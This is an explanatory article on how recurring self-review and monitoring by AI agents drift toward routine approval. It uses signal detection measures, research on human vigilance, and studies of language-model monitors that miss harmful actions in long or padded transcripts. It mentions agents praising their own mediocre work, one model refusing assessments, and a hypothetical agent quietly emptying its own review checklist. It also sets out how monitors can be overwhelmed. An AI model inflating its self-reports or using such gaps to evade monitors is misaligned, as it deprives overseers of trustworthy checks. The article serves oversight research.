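# Why recurring self-review by AI agents turns into routine approval, and what prevents it

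## What recurring self-review is and how to tell whether it has decayed

Recurring self-review is a check that an artificial intelligence (AI) agent repeatedly makes of its own work or conduct, either on a schedule or after each stage of a task. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers ask agents to review themselves because agents can work for hours with nobody watching, and a second look takes little extra effort. The risk is that the reviewer rubber-stamps the work, giving approvals that depend little on whether the work is sound. Some reviewers may do this from the start, and others may develop the habit over time.

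A language model draws on its training and on the text in its context window to produce each output. The window has a limited size and holds instructions, user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier outputs. To start a self-review, the software around the model only has to add an instruction to the window, such as a request to check whether a feature works. The model then writes a verdict, which stays in the window unless something removes it, so the model reads it again at the next review.

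### Two agents that check themselves

Anthropic has described a system that builds whole web applications from a short request. One agent writes a plan. Another, the generator, builds the application one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and is instructed to evaluate its own work at the end of each sprint before handing it on for testing. A request for a retro video-game maker led to a plan of 16 features over ten sprints, which meant ten self-evaluations in one build.

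The engineer who built the system distrusted such self-evaluations because agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a human would find it plainly mediocre. This was most common in matters of taste, such as page design, that no test can settle. Anthropic therefore gave the judging to a separate evaluator agent. The account does not compare the first sprint with the tenth, so the leniency it describes is a weakness present from the start.

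The other case is OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents that keep their own files and notes and continue running when nobody is talking to them. They keep running partly through the heartbeat, a turn that the software starts on a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a design in which the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and sends the model a fixed prompt. The prompt tells the model to follow a short checklist if there is one, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention, in which case the user sees nothing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer arrangement in which the heartbeat is an ordinary scheduled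 job called "Proactive check", with the same half-hour default.

The check runs in the agent's main session, the conversation in which the user gives it work, unless the user chooses a fresh one. OpenClaw presents the fresh session mostly as a way to save money, since it cuts each run from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000. A fresh session also changes what the model reads before it answers. The chat display hides all-clear replies, but the stored transcript can keep them, so a model running its fortieth check of the day in the main session may first read many of its own earlier all-clears.

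A heartbeat is only partly a self-review. OpenClaw's sample checklist has the agent check for urgent inbox items as well as blocked tasks, and the agent reviews its own conduct only if the checklist includes that. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions, is closer to a self-review. It has the agent go over its recent daily notes every few days, move anything of lasting value into long-term files and delete what is out of date.

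Other products work similarly. OpenAI's *Automations* lets users of the coding agent Codex choose between "heartbeat-style" wake-ups in an existing thread and standalone runs that start fresh, and Codex automatically archives runs with nothing to report. One of OpenAI's sample prompts has Codex read its session files from the past day and improve any instructions it had trouble with, without requiring it to change anything. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats* allows a scheduled turn to end with only a silence marker.

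The documentation describes a design and doesn't measure what the checks miss, so it isn't evidence that heartbeats decay. The design makes silence the normal answer, which is reasonable because few people would keep an assistant that messaged them every half hour. But a week of unbroken NO_REPLY can mean either that nothing needed reporting or that the heartbeat missed something that did.

### Measuring a reviewer

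To tell those weeks apart, someone has to know which items were faulty. Two rates then describe the reviewer's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses.

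The theory treats a verdict as a comparison. Each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above a cut-off. Faulty items look worse on average, but impressions scatter, so some sound items look bad and some faulty ones look fine. One can picture two overlapping bell curves of equal width along a line, with the sound items on the left and the faulty items on the right. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the point midway between the peaks. Both use the standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's spread, as their unit:

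d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The reviewer is reluctant to flag items if c is positive and ready to flag them if c is negative, though some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the reading.

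Suppose that 1,000 reviews, about three weeks of half-hourly checks, cover 50 faulty items and 950 sound ones. At first the reviewer catches 40 of the faulty items and wrongly flags 95 of the sound ones. H is 0.80 and F is 0.10, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is 0.22. The reviewer flags 135 items and passes the other 865, an approval rate of 86.5%.

Later the hit rate drops to 0.50. Perhaps the reviewer can still tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag them. In that case d′ is still 2.12, and because z(0.50) is 0, z(F) must be −2.12, so F is about 0.017. The reviewer would then flag 25 faulty items and 16 sound ones, and about 96% of all items would pass.

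Alternatively, F may have stayed at 0.10. In that case d′ has fallen to 1.28 and the reviewer really has become worse at telling good work from bad, yet only 88% of items pass. Here too c rises, to 0.64, although the cut-off has not moved relative to the sound items. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifted as they moved closer together.

If the criterion c had stayed at 0.22 while the hit rate fell to 0.50, the false alarm rate would have risen to about 33% and the approval rate would have fallen to 66%. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe fewer hits together with more false alarms as the usual sign of lost sensitivity, whereas a stricter demand for evidence lowers both.

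| What happened (1,000 reviews) | Faulty items | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 95 | 86.5% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewer more reluctant | 50 | 25 | 16 | 96% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Reviewer less able, F unchanged | 50 | 25 | 95 | 88% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Reviewer less able, c unchanged | 50 | 25 | 314 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
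| Work improved, reviewer unchanged | 10 | 8 | 99 | 89% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewer more able | 50 | 40 | 19 | 94% | 2.90 | 0.61 |

The approval rate depends on three unknowns: the share of items that are faulty (p), the reviewer's hit rate (H) and its false-alarm rate (F). It equals p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F). When faults are rare, the second term is much larger than the first, so the rate mostly reflects how often the reviewer flags sound work. A reviewer that missed all 50 faults but kept its false-alarm rate at 10% would pass 90.5% of items, only four points more than at the start. The rate also rises when the work improves. With 10 faulty items instead of 50, the unchanged reviewer would pass 89%, a larger rise than the one that accompanied the fall in d′ to 1.28. A rising approval rate can therefore result from a failing reviewer, an improving agent, or a reviewer that flags less sound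 work.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the example, the share of correct verdicts rises from 89.5% to about 96% when the reviewer becomes reluctant to flag faults, even though it now misses half of them.

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. They varied how detailed an account of checking accompanied each recommendation. Pooled across the models, the hit rate never fell below 99%. In the most susceptible model, the rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. The criterion had shifted toward rejection, the opposite of rubber-stamping, and tracking only caught errors would not have revealed the shift.

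*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction, toward leniency. Three models reviewed mathematical solutions that humans had verified as correct, after a completed audit and repair of a different problem had been placed in the context window. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated earlier exchange of the same length. That drop alone doesn't show that the models judged more accurately. Tests on a second set of solutions, which contained real errors, showed that the criterion had shifted in all 15 combinations of model and wording, while no change in d′ survived statistical correction (the test for d′ was about half as sensitive). In a hand inspection of 50 of the false alarms, 82% were simply wrong, so greater reluctance to flag errors isn't always harmful.

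The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which a jury's instructions about reasonable doubt changed its willingness to convict but not its ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. A sterner prompt may affect an agent in a similar way, so that a reviewer reluctant to flag faults catches some it would have missed but also raises more false alarms. It would do much less for a reviewer that can't tell faulty work from sound work.

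The measures also have weaknesses. A reviewer that rubber-stamps everything has H = 0 and F = 0, where z has no finite value. Many researchers set d′ to 0 in that case. A common correction instead adds 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. With 50 faulty and 950 sound items, that correction would give a reviewer that never flagged anything a d′ of about 0.94, purely because the two groups differ in size. Any report of d′ should therefore include the raw counts. Skinner and Giesbrecht point to a related problem. If false alarms start close to zero, they have no room to fall, and reluctance to flag becomes indistinguishable from lost sensitivity. This could easily happen with an agent whose instructions discourage flagging.

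Calculating d′ this way also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models over 168,000 trials of telling correct from incorrect answers and found unequal widths in all of them, with width ratios from 0.52 to 0.84. At a ratio of 0.6, with the faulty items more widely spread, the reluctant reviewer in the example would appear to improve, with d′ rising from 2.12 to about 2.68, even though only the cut-off had moved. Small changes in d′ are therefore somewhat unreliable when the cut-off has moved a lot.

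### Weak from the start or getting weaker

Showing that a reviewer has decayed requires H and F from at least two points in time, on faults of similar difficulty. One way to get them is to use planted faults, which are known errors inserted on purpose. A single low hit rate is not enough, because a reviewer that catches half the faults in its sixth week may also have caught half in its first. In that case, a fresh session or a new schedule would have no better performance to restore. Difficulty matters because d′ depends on the faults as well as the reviewer. If an agent stops making crude mistakes but still makes subtle ones, its hit rate can fall even though its reviewing has not changed.

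"Over time" also covers three situations. One is a single long session, in which repeated reviews share a context window that fills with code, tool results and earlier verdicts. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills, and that some start to wrap up early as they near what they judge to be its limit. Developers can respond with compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, or with a reset, which clears the window and starts a new agent from a written handover. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but dropped them for Opus 4.5, in which the early finishing had largely disappeared. These observations come from agents doing work, and agents reviewing work might hold up better or worse over a long session.

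A different problem arises when an agent repeatedly criticises and revises the same draft. In Anthropic's experiments with page design, which used the separate evaluator, 5 to 15 rounds were typical. Scores rose and then levelled off, and the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. A shrinking list of complaints is a good sign if the earlier complaints led to repairs. But the remaining faults are disproportionately ones this reviewer is bad at seeing, so it can catch a smaller share of them each round even if its ability hasn't changed.

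Reviews spread over weeks, like the heartbeat, cover separate items on separate occasions. A human inspector carries memories and habits from one visit to the next, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change because it has reviewed something. If each check starts in a fresh session with the same model, prompt and files, the reviewer starts from the same place in week six as in week one. It can become laxer only if something outside the weights changes, such as the accumulated history of a main session or the agent's own notes, or if the provider switches to another model. In the earlier heartbeat design, the checklist could also change. OpenClaw let the agent rewrite it during a heartbeat, and the software skipped the check when the checklist existed but was effectively empty. An agent that kept trimming its list could therefore have ended its own reviews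 without ever returning a lenient verdict, though OpenClaw reports no case of this happening.

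## Why people who monitor for rare faults miss more of them

People who watch for rare events get worse at spotting them, often within half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the Second World War, when British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines, despite thorough training and an obvious reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his 1948 experiments are still the starting point for the subject.

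### Mackworth's clock

Shalev describes the task in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

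During a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of experiments that followed and reproduces curves from three laboratories. One curve falls from about 85% of signals detected to about 75%, and the other two start near 70% and end just above 50%. So even at the end of a long watch, these observers caught at least half of the signals, which is poor monitoring but far from routine approval.

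Some of the loss may have little to do with judgment. Teichner (1972) plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs in *Predicting Human Performance III*. When the signal was stationary, such as a light that changed in brightness, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The loss was larger when the signal moved, as the clock hand does, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. The smooth curve is partly a product of averaging. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that it describes groups well but rarely fits one person's record.

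### What declines

In signal detection theory, observers who detect less may have lost sensitivity (d′) or adopted a stricter criterion (c). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. The same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in observers who watched a smoothly moving clock hand for brief pauses. Klein and Feltmate point out that Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less.

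For a while, the evidence favored the criterion as the explanation. In the late 1970s, the psychologist John Swets reviewed about 30 more studies and concluded that the criterion grew stricter in almost all of them, while d′ rarely fell, and by about 20% when it did. Parasuraman narrowed the exceptions to tasks that combined a fast stream of items with a comparison from memory, such as judging whether a tone is slightly louder than the usual one.

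See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by a measure of the scatter in the data. The average was 0.71, a substantial drop, and the great majority of conditions showed some decline. Sensitivity also fell in tasks outside Parasuraman's combination. The drop averaged 0.91 in slow tasks where observers had everything they needed in front of them and the signal was a physical change, such as a change in brightness, though only seven conditions were of that kind. See and colleagues concluded that keeping watch erodes the ability to tell signals from non-signals in a wide variety of tasks.

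Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) disputed this. Many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people raise almost no false alarms, which can produce the floor effect that Skinner and Giesbrecht warn of, where a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. To demonstrate this effect, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group saw these targets among words for everyday objects. The other group also saw lures, words for animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and led people to raise false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when it was calculated from all responses. When the researchers compared only targets with lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

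In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to Thomson and colleagues' theory, methods and procedure. Klein and Feltmate partly agree, because Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the older literature, including experiments with plenty of false alarms. The floor effect is a good reason to distrust many measurements of d′, but it can't explain a fall in sensitivity when the false-alarm rate was never near the floor.

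A third possibility is that people briefly stop paying attention. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, daydreams through a quarter of the items and lets them all pass. The hit rate drops to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate to 0.075. The calculated d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.69, and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59. The reviewer seems less able to detect faults and more reluctant to flag them, although it judges the items it examines just as it did before.

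Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't distinguish lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, so McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used signals of varying strength. Plotting the share of items a person flags against signal strength gives an S-shaped curve. Lost sensitivity flattens the curve, and a stricter criterion shifts it toward stronger signals. Lapses lower its ceiling, because someone who isn't looking misses even the strongest signals. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three.

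Of the three mechanisms, loss of sensitivity has the weakest support in later studies. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles and colleagues, 2021), an online replication, reported decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence of reduced sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people doing a different task, names the other two mechanisms in its title. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, reached the same result. McCarley, who had reported the loss of sensitivity, co-authored both replications. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, adds a change in the rate of guessing to the mechanisms and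 again finds no loss of sensitivity.

Some recent experiments still report a loss of sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell steeply over an 18-minute task among people who received no feedback. But the researchers calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, and lapses can also lower it. On balance, the stricter criterion is the best-established change, and lapses are the next best established. A true loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some fast and difficult tasks, but it is likely to be smaller and less general than the 1995 analysis implied.

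The curve method would also work for an automated reviewer. If the reviewer passed obvious planted faults as often as subtle ones, a somewhat stricter criterion for reporting faults could not fully explain its misses.

### Why it declines

One explanation is that telling signals from non-signals uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them, so performance should fall most in demanding tasks and in tired people. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies that found both effects. But harder tasks don't always produce steeper declines. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, first measured how well people could tell two lines apart and then had them watch for the difference. Those who were right 90% of the time showed no decline, and those who were right 75% of the time showed a sharp one. At 60%, where the task was hardest, the decline was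 milder, perhaps because accuracy was already close to chance and had less room to fall.

The opposite explanation is underload. Watching is dull, so attention drifts to other thoughts and people continue the task without thinking much about it. If this is right, people should report more daydreaming as the session goes on, miss even obvious signals, and do better when the task is more engaging. People do report being off task more often as time passes, and in some experiments they performed better with a second task to do than with one easy task alone. One study found a clear decline in performance under both light and heavy mental load but none under moderate load, which would reconcile the two explanations. Another study did not reproduce this pattern.

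Other researchers think that people keep the same mental resources throughout but use them differently as time passes, because watching seems less and less worthwhile compared with whatever else they could be thinking about. If they are right, motivation should matter a good deal. Rewards do improve performance, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the improvement as a brief burst.

Adjustment to rarity is the explanation that bears most directly on approval rates. Observers often start by overestimating how common signals will be. The experiments encourage this. Teichner complained that researchers usually gave people a short practice in which signals came much faster than in the test. As the session goes on, observers learn the real rate and respond less often. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this account. People at first reported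 more signals than there were, and then their reports fell toward the true number.

If that is right, hits and false alarms should fall together while d′ stays constant, and making signals more common should reverse the change. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), signals made up between 2% and 36% of the items. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, d′ did not, and the criterion tightened more when signals were rare. Reece raised the share of signals during a listening session, which made the criterion less strict and reduced the decline. Practice should also help, because someone who already knows how rare the signals are has no overestimate to correct. Performance fell during each of the first three daily sessions but held steady on the fourth and fifth.

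Adjustment to rarity doesn't explain why people miss plain signals, or why half an hour of rest restores performance, since people presumably remember after a break how rare the signals were. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. That seems right, and it limits how far findings about people apply to software. Tired eyes and boredom have no obvious counterpart in a language model, whose behaviour over long transcripts has to be studied separately. Adjustment to rarity could occur in a language model, because it requires only that the reviewer take account of how common faults are.

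### When faults are rare

Rarity makes people miss a larger share of targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, the volunteers often gave up on an image in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. The prevalence effect is one reason that airports insert artificial threats into baggage X-rays.

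The vigilance decrement develops during a session. The prevalence effect depends on how common faults are in a setting, so a reviewer who works where faults are rare may miss many of them from the first day.

Missing more rare faults can even be the sensible policy. For any item, a reviewer can ask how much likelier its appearance would be if it were faulty than if it were sound. That number is the likelihood ratio. Let p be the share of items that are faulty. The odds that this item is faulty are then the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to flag the item only if its likelihood ratio exceeds

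β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of all items are faulty (p = 0.5), β is 1, so the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like faulty work than sound work. If only 1% of items are faulty (p = 0.01), β is 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the reviewer should flag an item only when it looks 99 times more typical of faulty work than of sound work.

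When the two bell curves have equal width, β corresponds to the criterion c = ln(β)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the results of this formula for the reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.12.

| Share of faulty items | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β | c | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
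| 1% | equal | 99 | 2.17 | 13% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 1.08 | 49% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |

The second row describes a reviewer who can tell good work from bad quite well, makes the best possible use of that ability, and still passes 87% of the faults. In 1,000 items with 10 faults, this reviewer makes about nine mistakes, nearly all misses. Keeping the criterion at 0 would produce about 145 mistakes, nearly all false alarms. Approving everything without looking would produce 10, so when faults are this rare and misses and false alarms count equally, the best review is barely better than none.

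Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm. A missed tumour or a deleted database is far worse than an unnecessary second look, and the last row shows that a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm cancels the effect of rarity. So whether a high approval rate is reasonable depends on how common faults are and how bad a miss would be, and someone outside the review has to supply both estimates. An agent told to stay silent unless something needs attention has some indication that false alarms are bad, but perhaps none of how bad a miss would be.

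A reviewer that reasons correctly from incomplete feedback could also get steadily more lenient, because it would underestimate p. As a hypothetical example, suppose that faults make up 1% of items, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer starts at the right criterion, catching 49% of faults. If it never hears about the faults it missed and estimates p from its confirmed catches, it will put p at 0.49%. The formula then gives a stricter criterion for flagging, at which the reviewer catches 36% of faults. That lowers its estimate again, and the next hit rate is about 31%. In this calculation the hit rate eventually settles near 25%, with sensitivity unchanged throughout.

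### Two tests at work

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance over time comes largely from making people monitor things they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines appear among drivers of partly automated cars and in military surveillance. Two large studies of professional inspectors had conflicting results.

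Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited nearly 4% fewer violations for each additional hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to run past the usual end of their working day, and more when the place they had just inspected had done badly. The schedules were not randomised, so the estimates depend on statistical controls for differences between the establishments.

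Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial in English breast screening, where two readers examine every woman's mammograms. Normally both readers may go through a batch in the same order, so if their vigilance declines toward the end, both are least vigilant for the same women. In half of the batches in the trial, the second reader worked in reverse order so that at least one reader would be fairly fresh for each woman's images. If vigilance declined over a batch, this should have caught more cancers. Among nearly 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within chance.

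That comparison tests a remedy and might have missed a small decrement. A later analysis of the trial's readings, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), tested for one directly. As readers moved through a batch, they worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that high stakes help to explain why mammogram readers maintain their performance.

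Stakes probably explain only part of the difference, since food inspectors also know that their work protects people from illness. The jobs also differ in how much work a flag creates for the person who raises it. An inspector who cites a violation has to document it and perhaps argue with the owner, which late in the afternoon means getting home later. A reader who recalls a woman for more tests mostly passes the work to someone else. Inspectors cited fewer violations when a visit might overrun, which fits this explanation, because the late hour makes a citation more burdensome without making a dirty kitchen harder to see.

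Experience with rare faults may also matter. Screening readers see cancer in fewer than one case in a hundred, so after years of this they start each batch already expecting few cancers and have little to adjust. Food violations are far more common, so rarity probably doesn't explain the inspectors' decline. The screening batches were also short, with a median of 35 women, while the inspectors' decline built up over a working day.

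The two studies also measured different things. Further tests established whether the women whom the readers recalled had cancer. Ibanez and Toffel counted citations, and nobody re-inspected the kitchens to see what the inspectors had missed. Their result is good evidence that inspectors cite fewer violations as the day goes on, but it can't show whether they overlooked violations, saw them and let them go, or became less inclined to cite trivial ones.

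### Rest breaks

Shalev reports that in Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. On that schedule, nobody watches the screen for a third of the time unless someone else takes over. In a short history of the field, Noyes lists breaks, feedback and shorter spells of work among the measures that Mackworth's later experiments supported.

Much shorter pauses also help. Jenkins (1958) had people watch a Mackworth clock while also responding to flashes of light. Without pauses, they detected fewer of the clock's signals and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In another early experiment, which measured only response speed, a longer interruption after 40 minutes brought a larger recovery.

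Some of the benefit usually credited to rest may come from breaking the monotony. One group in Mackworth's study watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but it rose sharply once the message came. Telling people in advance to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, had no effect. Because the message both interrupted the task and encouraged the group, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

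Unlike a break, feedback can show observers what they missed. In the 18-minute experiment on periodic feedback, people who received it still lost some sensitivity, but well under half as much as those who did not, and their criterion for flagging a fault tightened less. A break may restore wandering attention, but an observer who has come to expect too few faults can return fully rested and just as reluctant to flag them. Hemmerich and colleagues accordingly say that rest periods restore vigilance fully or only in part.

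## Whether language models miss more as a session grows longer

A language model's weights don't change between reviews, so if it misses more faults late in a session, the cause must be the amount of text in its context window, the position of the fault in that text, or the content of the rest of the text. A rest break would not help, and the nearest equivalent is to remove text from the window.

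*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses "fatigue" to mean a measurable decline during a single run, in which a model gives less weight to its original instructions, its internal state drifts and its predictions become too certain or too erratic. This only loosely resembles human tiredness, because a person begins a watch fresh, whereas with enough neutral filler in the input, the models' attention to the instructions was close to zero from the start. The models were also far smaller than the ones that usually run agents. In *Context Rot*, which popularised the more common name for such declines, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) kept tasks simple, varied only the length of the input, and found that 18 models became less reliable as it grew, though unevenly.

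### Reviewers of long transcripts

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on missed faults. Martin and Roger asked Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 whether a coding agent had done anything harmful in the transcript of its session. Such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of reviewers rarely went beyond 100,000. Martin and Roger therefore added harmless activity from other sessions to transcripts that contained a harmful action. When they put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity first, the models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcript.

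These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting miss rates. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less, so the reviewer that deteriorated most had missed very few harmful actions in short transcripts.

The models did worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before it and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% when the model answered without reasoning first. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

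It is less clear whether the models lost sensitivity to harmful actions or began to require more evidence before flagging them. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts until each model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely. With so few false alarms, the two explanations are hard to distinguish, as in many experiments on human vigilance. Padding also makes harmful actions a smaller share of what the model reads, so the test changes length and rarity together. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models could spot the obvious harmful actions when the transcript stopped right after them, even with all the earlier harmless activity still in place.

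In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found a more uneven pattern. Xu asked models to judge whether an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another. A single transcript isn't enough to tell in this test, because the leaked value is exactly as plausible as the correct one. Xu therefore also gave the models a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the answer if the value differed between the runs. Given the second run and the rule, nine models averaged 90% accuracy on short exchanges.

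Xu then tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The other five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, and short-session scores did not predict which models would fail. The average across models fell smoothly, although no single model followed that curve.

Xu's models were older than Martin and Roger's, and 64 short turns are probably a tiny fraction of 800,000 tokens. The rule also told the models exactly what to compare. So the five steady models might still decline in much longer sessions, but their results show that a longer session doesn't automatically make a reviewer worse.

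Long context can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models rate how suspicious transcripts of an agent handling bank transfers were, on a five-point scale. Each harmful transcript had a nearly identical harmless twin, so the gap between the two groups' average scores measures how well a model told them apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap nearly vanished beyond 50,000 tokens. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, harmless work sometimes received higher scores than harmful work. A reviewer that scored work this way would flag plenty of sound work, and its verdicts would be as uninformative as routine approval.

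The scores may have converged at 30,000 tokens partly because of how the researchers built the test. In two of the four kinds of transcript, the share of added material jumped from about a tenth or less to nearly half at that length. In a third kind, the share never rose much above a tenth but the scores still converged, so the added material can't fully explain the convergence. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess one kind of transcript in 80% to 100% of cases, including the shortest ones, so growing length doesn't explain those refusals.

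Finding the faulty step is harder than noticing that something is wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), every model did worse on longer transcripts, losing 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points when judging individual steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points when looking for the first error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to identify the step that caused a task to fail. They were right 41.5% to 52.5% of the time on tool-use tasks that averaged 29 steps, but only 7% to 17% on coding tasks that averaged 120. Six of the seven also did worse on a set that averaged fewer than nine steps than on the 29-step tasks, so length was not the only influence.

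Some of this decline would occur even if the reviewer's ability stayed the same, because a longer transcript contains more errors and more steps from which to pick the right one. Qi and colleagues had people label 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others.

Most models did worse on long transcripts, but some held steady, and there was no single length at which reviewing broke down. Developers need to test a reviewer on transcripts as long as those it will review in use. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. It proposes a preregistered test of transcript length as the next step. None of these studies used a reviewer model released since mid-2026, so it is unknown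 whether the newest models have the same weakness.

### Agents that review their own sessions

Martin and Roger, Xu, and Yang and colleagues all tested models that read a finished transcript, not agents reviewing their own work partway through a session. Such an agent may have its earlier verdicts in its context window, and it may judge an action more leniently because the conversation presents the action as its own.

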